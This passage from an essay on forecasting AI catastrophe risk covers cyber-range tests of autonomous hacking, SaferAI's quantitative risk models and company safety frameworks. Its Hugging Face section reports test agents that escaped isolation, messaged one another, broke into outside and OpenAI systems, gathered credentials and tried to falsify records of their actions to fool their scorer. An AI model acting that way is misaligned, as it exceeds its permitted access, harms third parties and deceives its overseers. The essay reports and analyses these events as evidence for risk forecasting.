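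Newer models have reopened the question of how much AI helps novices. Participants did most of their work with models available by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only for the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and better models may make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles may be harder to remove. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

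### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined a longer part of the path. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, although an earlier estimate was 14. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

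AISI also tests skills separately, using puzzles in which a model has to find and exploit one weakness. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. A forecaster would far underestimate the model's chance of finishing the whole 32-step attack by raising 73% to the 32nd power, which gives about one in 24,000. Many steps in a real attack are easier than an expert-level puzzle, and a model that fails at a step can often try again. But a forecaster could also overestimate a model that does well at every puzzle but, in a long attack, loses track of something it found twenty steps earlier.

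Running the whole chain avoids both errors. The proportion of attempts that succeed directly estimates the product in the chain rule, including every dependence between the steps. Nobody has to imagine what the model would do at step 25 if it had got through the first 24, a kind of imagining that Yudkowsky thought people did badly.

However, a chain tests a model on later steps only if the model reaches them. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is of an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers that came first, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have handled the equipment. The newer version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

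Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so these results don't prove that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. The longer trend is clearer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on the same computing budget. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving the models ten times the budget improved their results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running them.

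The ability has also spread. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best American models later finished The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, finished it once in ten. A company can block a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

All these success rates depend on conditions that favour the attacker. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. In a real company, a security team might notice the intruder at the fifth step and disconnect it before it could attempt the other 27. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI attacks at the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange*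 (2026) tested models against some automatic defences. The models could get past some of these defences, but they left warning signs and were far from reliable over a whole attack.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In both the laboratory and the simulation, the AI did what someone had asked it to do. Many stories about losing control of AI require it to do something its developers have forbidden. An AI did so in July 2026 during a test at OpenAI, and the victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

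OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each *agent*, a copy of a model working on its own task, to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and later OpenAI's own. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

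OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected the scoring program to check their methods. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. The program did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

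The incident is good evidence for the step in which an AI takes unauthorised action outside a test. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and joined it anyway. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, whereas sceptics had dismissed earlier examples of misbehaviour because researchers had set up the situations to produce it. However, the conditions were unusual. The task was hacking, most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have classified the behaviour as unsafe.

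It also offers some support for Soares's argument that AIs will seek resources that are useful for many goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information for the group. Others researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found at least small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, but a method that fools the program may also work on people.

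The agents did not gain lasting control. People were slow to see what was happening, but they could stop it once they did. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model. This isn't entirely reassuring, because agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before staff responded to an alert on 19 July. Staff had noticed some of the unauthorised messages in May, and responders to an alert in June decided they didn't need to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

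The agents did not set out to hurt anyone, either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That counts against stories in which an AI hates people, but less against Yudkowsky and Soares's story, because the agents harmed Hugging Face as a side effect of pursuing a test score. But breaking into a company is very far from killing people, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

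METR found that of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A forecaster estimating a conditional probability from this figure should count the agents as one incident rather than 533 separate tests. Nearly all of them were copies of the same model, reading the same messages and urging one another on, much like the two pumps with the same careless mechanic. The incident also came to light because it went badly, so it can't show how often agents misbehave in this way, and METR did not look into whether it was part of a wider pattern.

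METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

### What one step says about the rest

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". How much it should raise a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe depends on how surprised she was. If a catastrophe can happen only after a certain step, then

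P(catastrophe given the step) = P(catastrophe) / P(the step)

Suppose two forecasters each gave a 1% chance to a catastrophe that requires an AI to attack an outside organisation against its developers' wishes. The first thought such an attack was 90% likely to happen at some point, and the second thought it was 10% likely. Learning that one has happened should raise the first forecaster's estimate of the catastrophe to 1.1% and the second's to 10%.

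He may find it absurd that a break-in at Hugging Face makes the end of the world ten times more likely. In that case his original numbers were wrong. By giving 10% to the attack and 1% to the catastrophe, he implied that one attack in ten would lead to catastrophe. If he thinks the figure is one in a thousand, he should have given the catastrophe 0.01% at the start, and his estimate should now be 0.1%.

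People who already expected AI to misbehave therefore have little reason to become much more worried because it did. They may treat the incident as proof of the whole story, when it mostly confirms a part they were already sure of. The misbehavior alone leaves the remaining steps, such as an AI keeping control after people notice, as uncertain as before. The incident does provide a little separate evidence about those steps, since the agents coordinated better than many people would have guessed and OpenAI noticed them late.

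The same caution applies to tests of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and was released without causing a cyber catastrophe. They are right that an ability to attack doesn't lead straight to a disaster, because somebody has to use it, get past any safeguards and beat the defenders. But a short period without a disaster is weak evidence about what will happen as models improve and more people get access to them.

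The opposite mistake is to treat a step as impossible because nobody has shown it can happen. In April 2026 AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

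Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's reservations about its test. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. A forecaster should raise her estimate that an AI can break into a hardened network, but remain unsure whether it could do so with skilled people trying to stop it.

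The same goes for Khlaaf's point that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. OpenAI had also meant to cut its agents off, but they got out through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. This is a good reason to check whether a facility described as isolated has a similar connection, but it isn't evidence that any nuclear facility does.

Experts overestimated AI in the biology trial and underestimated it on Zero Energy, so a forecaster can't correct expert estimates by shifting them all in one direction. She also shouldn't assign zero probability to an untested step, because that makes the estimated probability of the whole path zero, whatever the evidence for the other steps.

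## How to tie a catastrophe scenario to data

A count of past break-ins, a laboratory trial and a simulated attack can each provide evidence for a different step on a path to catastrophe. To combine them, a forecaster needs a *risk model*, which is a path with estimated probabilities and harms for its steps. She also has to record where each number came from, because the result of multiplying them doesn't show which were measured and which were guessed.

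In 2016 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew an early model of this kind, a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. It showed which failures would have to combine, but they had little data to put into it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, propose a way to put numbers into such a model. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where some records exist.

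### From ten attacks to twenty-four

The method multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two ransomware attacks a year, and 5% of the attempts succeed. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. That makes 100 × 2 × 0.05 = 10 successful attacks a year. If AI lets each group make three attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the number rises to 100 × 3 × 0.08 = 24. If each successful attack does $1 million in damage, the yearly total rises from $10 million to $24 million. Two modest increases, 1.5 times as many attempts and 1.6 times the success rate, combine to produce 2.4 times the damage.

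Murray and colleagues get to such numbers in six steps, starting with the choice of scenarios. In their example, combining types of attacker, target and attack method gives 560 scenarios, of which they keep only a few. They favour attacks that criminals already carry out and drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. Their main criterion is therefore precedent, whereas an author who begins with extinction chooses scenarios by their outcome.

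Analysts then break each scenario down by working back from the harm to the steps it requires, as an engineer does when building a fault tree. They stop when an expert could estimate each step. For example, an expert can draw on everything she has seen to judge whether a government's hackers could get into a network. If the analysts split that question into five possible routes into the network, they can match each route to a test, but they may leave out a sixth that she would have allowed for.

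In the third step, analysts estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from past frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues planted three false figures among the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that review catches gross errors, but the test covered only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

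Next, the analysts choose *indicators*, which are observable quantities or events that should change an estimate. Murray and colleagues mainly use scores on standard tests of AI systems, because anyone can repeat a test cheaply when a new system comes out. A trial like the one with novices in a virus laboratory measures uplift more directly, but it is expensive and applies only to the systems its participants used.

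In the fifth step, experts estimate how much an AI would help a criminal, because a test score alone doesn't measure this. They assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate the probability that a gang with full access to that AI would succeed at, say, writing the malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in between. Then they discuss their answers and estimate again.

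Expert opinion is the weakest part of the method, and the estimate of AI's effect depends on it. Experts overestimated how much AI would help in the virus laboratory, and collecting opinions carefully can't correct them when they are wrong in the same direction.

### How the uncertainty spreads

The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final answer. In the ransomware example, suppose that with AI the groups might make two, three or four attempts a year, that 5%, 8% or 14% of attempts might succeed, and that the three values in each set are equally likely. Combining the two sets gives nine possible results.

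| Successful attacks a year | 5% succeed | 8% succeed | 14% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts per group | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 attempts per group | 15 | 24 | 42 |
| 4 attempts per group | 20 | 32 | 56 |

Real models have too many inputs for a table, so analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, it would produce each of the nine results about equally often. Their average is 27, slightly above the 24 given by the middle values. The results range from 10, where AI makes no difference, to 56.

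The forecaster can also see which measurement would help her most. If a trial established that the success rate was 8%, the range would narrow to between 16 and 32. If a study instead established that the groups made three attempts, the range would still run from 15 to 42. If the two studies would cost about the same, she should measure the success rate first.

Picking each input separately can make the answer look too certain. An expert who thinks AI is nearly useless to criminals will probably give low figures for both attempts and success. To keep these linked estimates together, Murray and colleagues take all the inputs in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert says two attempts and a 5% chance of success, another says three and 8%, and a third says four and 14%. The only possible totals are then 10, 24 and 56 attacks. The average rises to 30, and the chance of 56 attacks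 rises from one in nine to one in three.

None of this improves the inputs, but a forecaster can show readers how well grounded each one is by labeling it as measured, bounded by a physical limit, or based on judgment. The labels for the invented example might look like this.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 100 | Both judged |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 3 | Measured without AI, judged with it, and bounded at 6 |
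| Success rate | 5% | 8% | Measured without AI, judged with it |

The bound of six attempts per group assumes that an attack takes at least two months and that a group can run only one at a time. It rules out very little, since 100 groups making six attempts each could still succeed 600 times. A physical limit is much more useful when a path to catastrophe would require more than the limit allows, as with RAND's count of nuclear warheads.

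The labels also show that both measured figures describe the world without AI, so the rise from 10 attacks to 24 is based entirely on judgment, however good the crime statistics are.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. In seven of the nine models, AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected yearly damage. Those systems' best scores on the two tests used as indicators were only 55% for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% for BountyBench, which uses 40 real software weaknesses. The estimated damage was much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both tests.

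Very few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to make these estimates. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that alone required up to 50 estimates from each of them, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible figures.

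On the ransomware scenario, which both the human experts and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, their product, the total damage, would be 97% too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than the AI did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

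The two exceptions among the nine are government spying and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI oddly seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as

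(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million. The average is $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely figure at $1 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million. AI then appears to have prevented three quarters of the damage, but the average fell only because the expert's range leaves out the very bad cases.

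Fraudulent emails showed the largest increase from current AI, but neither test measures how well an AI can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to extrapolate from hacking tasks. AI quite plausibly helps criminals write convincing emails, but for this scenario the test scores add little to that judgment. The models also leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster than defenders do.

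Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The numbers are still useful, because someone who disagrees can point to the one she disputes, and evidence could show that some of them are wrong. One model predicts that once AI can complete every task in BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that steal a company's data and lock it. Security firms should be able to see an increase that large. If AI reaches that level and the attacks don't increase, something in the model is wrong. This is the kind of falsifiable claim that Heidy Khlaaf asked for, although it concerns crime rather than extinction.

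### What the models leave out

Extinction is harder to model this way because there are no past cases to provide a baseline. Multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so the forecaster has to estimate an absolute probability without the best-grounded part of the method. Murray and colleagues believe their approach would also work for loss of control, but they haven't tested it there. They also warn that it probably underestimates total harm when rare, enormous disasters account for much of it, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

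More data wouldn't solve every problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and some of its authors also developed the SaferAI method. It points out that any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so adding up the results may give a lower bound. If the modelled paths accounted for 60% of successful attacks, a forecast of 24 successful attacks should have been 40. Analysts normally allow for missing causes by adding a term for everything else, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. The mechanics' mistakes with the car fault tree suggest that a forecaster who includes this term should probably make it larger than feels right.

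A lower bound can show that a danger is serious enough to act on, but not that an AI system is safe. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included paths aren't too high, which sceptics dispute.

Another difficulty is that some steps depend on one another. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, but most models treat the two as independent. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45. Estimating all of these relationships would require so many extra guesses that a model that included them could be less reliable than one that assumed independence.

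Researchers also disagree about what structure to use. Some work back from the harm with a fault tree, some work forward from an initial event, and some prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events whose probabilities it affects. Two teams could therefore model the same catastrophe in ways that are hard to compare. Each structure also represents a single point in time, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

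Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and comparing the results. Suppose one model predicts 24 successful attacks and another predicts 240, but both show that keeping backups would prevent more damage than training staff. A company can choose backups without knowing which total is right. The agreement would be more convincing if the models drew on different experts and data, since two models built on the same mistaken opinion will also agree.

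The workshop's participants disagreed about using AI to replace scarce experts. AI would be much cheaper, but future systems might recognise that they are assessing the danger from AI and give biased answers. A forecaster can guard against this by having people estimate some of the same inputs, as Murray and colleagues did, though they had the resources to do this for only one scenario in nine.

### How AI companies model threats

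Some AI companies have started to build catastrophe scenarios into their safety policies. Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps "the potential causal pathways" to them. In one outcome, an AI breaks into a large, well-protected company network without human help. To do this, the AI would have to enter the network, gain more access, move between machines, find sensitive data and take it out. Meta then proposes testing whether an AI can solve difficult hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

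Meta works backward from a catastrophe to decide what to measure, and the method suits that purpose. If the catastrophe it has chosen is unlikely, Meta wastes some testing. The method also gives outsiders a specific path to catastrophe to criticise. For example, they could ask whether an AI could complete every step while a security team was trying to stop it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. xAI's policy breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, but none of the twelve companies published figures for how likely or how severe its scenarios were. No company clearly promised to update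 its scenarios when testers found something unexpected.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with an excellent but private model would score badly, and one with a foolish but well-documented model could score well. The assessors work at SaferAI, which developed the method described above and helped one of the companies, G42, write its policy. They published their reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can check them. The policies have since changed. Anthropic, for instance, replaced the assessed version in February 2026.

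### Acting before the evidence is complete

RAND advised policymakers in April 2026 to plan for scenarios that are plausible and consequential, and to tie the plans to observable triggers instead of disputing exact probabilities. A government could, for example, agree now that companies must store an AI system more securely if it passes a certain test. Officials who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.4% and at 3% might both accept this rule, because neither has to concede anything until a system passes the test.

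This still requires some judgment of probability. People can imagine far more than five scenarios, so a government with money for five plans has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to deserve one. But it needs only a rough ranking, which Jackson and colleagues think imperfect models can provide.

Waiting for a trigger is dangerous because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to respond. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worst for extinction. Jackson and colleagues observe that forecasters normally validate a risk model by comparing it with what happened, but a model of this risk is meant to help prevent the event.

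A planner can partly allow for this by setting the trigger well below the level that worries her. Suppose that AI systems would become dangerous once they could complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and that a safeguard takes a year to put in place. At the four-month doubling time that METR found, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold in a year, so work on the safeguard should start when AI can complete 20-hour tasks. If the doubling time fell to three months, the work should start at 10-hour tasks.

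An early trigger will produce more false alarms, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as more testing or tighter security. More expensive measures can wait for stronger signs if they can be put in place quickly enough. Planners should also be wary of relying on experts to estimate how much time is left, since AISI's prediction about its hardened network was wrong.

A trigger is also of little use if nobody has agreed what to do when it goes off. The June alert had this problem, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after it.

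Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed have triggers too vague to settle a dispute over whether they have been met. A typical trigger is an AI giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a weapon, with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI has a more precise trigger for AI that improves itself. It is met if progress equal to the step from its o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether this has happened.

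The promised responses are even weaker. The four best companies scored only 50% for their commitments to stop development if safeguards prove inadequate. Meta's commitment applies only if its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies had equally dangerous systems, each could argue that its own wasn't unique.

In most of the policies, the triggers also depend only on the AI itself. The danger could increase without any new system, for example if criminals found a cheaper way to use an old one. Triggers should therefore include events outside the laboratory, such as a rise in successful attacks.

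### A procedure for a forecaster

A forecaster who starts from a catastrophe can still produce something others can check. These six steps follow from the evidence.

1. State what the forecast is for. A path that is good enough to show that an outcome is possible, or to help choose a safeguard, may be far too weak to support a probability. A forecaster who has only a story shouldn't attach a number to it.

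2. Build forward from the present as well. This brings back the branches that end safely, like the bridge engineer's divers. It's best to give this job to people who haven't seen the ending, unlike the authors of *AI 2027* when they wrote their second draft.

3. List rival paths and other endings, including good ones, and add an entry for everything not on the list. Make the probabilities of the endings total 100%, since even Tetlock's experts went over.

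4. Label the support for each step as measured, bounded or judged, and give the judged steps wide ranges, since experts have been wrong about AI in both directions. Where the same ability affects several steps, change those steps together when calculating the range.

5. Apply physical limits, using quantities that the author of the scenario didn't choose, as RAND did with warheads and the critics of RCP8.5 did with coal. If a path needs more of something than exists, the estimates for its other steps no longer matter.

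6. Publish indicators that would lower the estimate, with dates and amounts. The conditional trees produced some good candidates, such as the question about people's money and votes. Readers will know the answer to that one by 2030, long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100.
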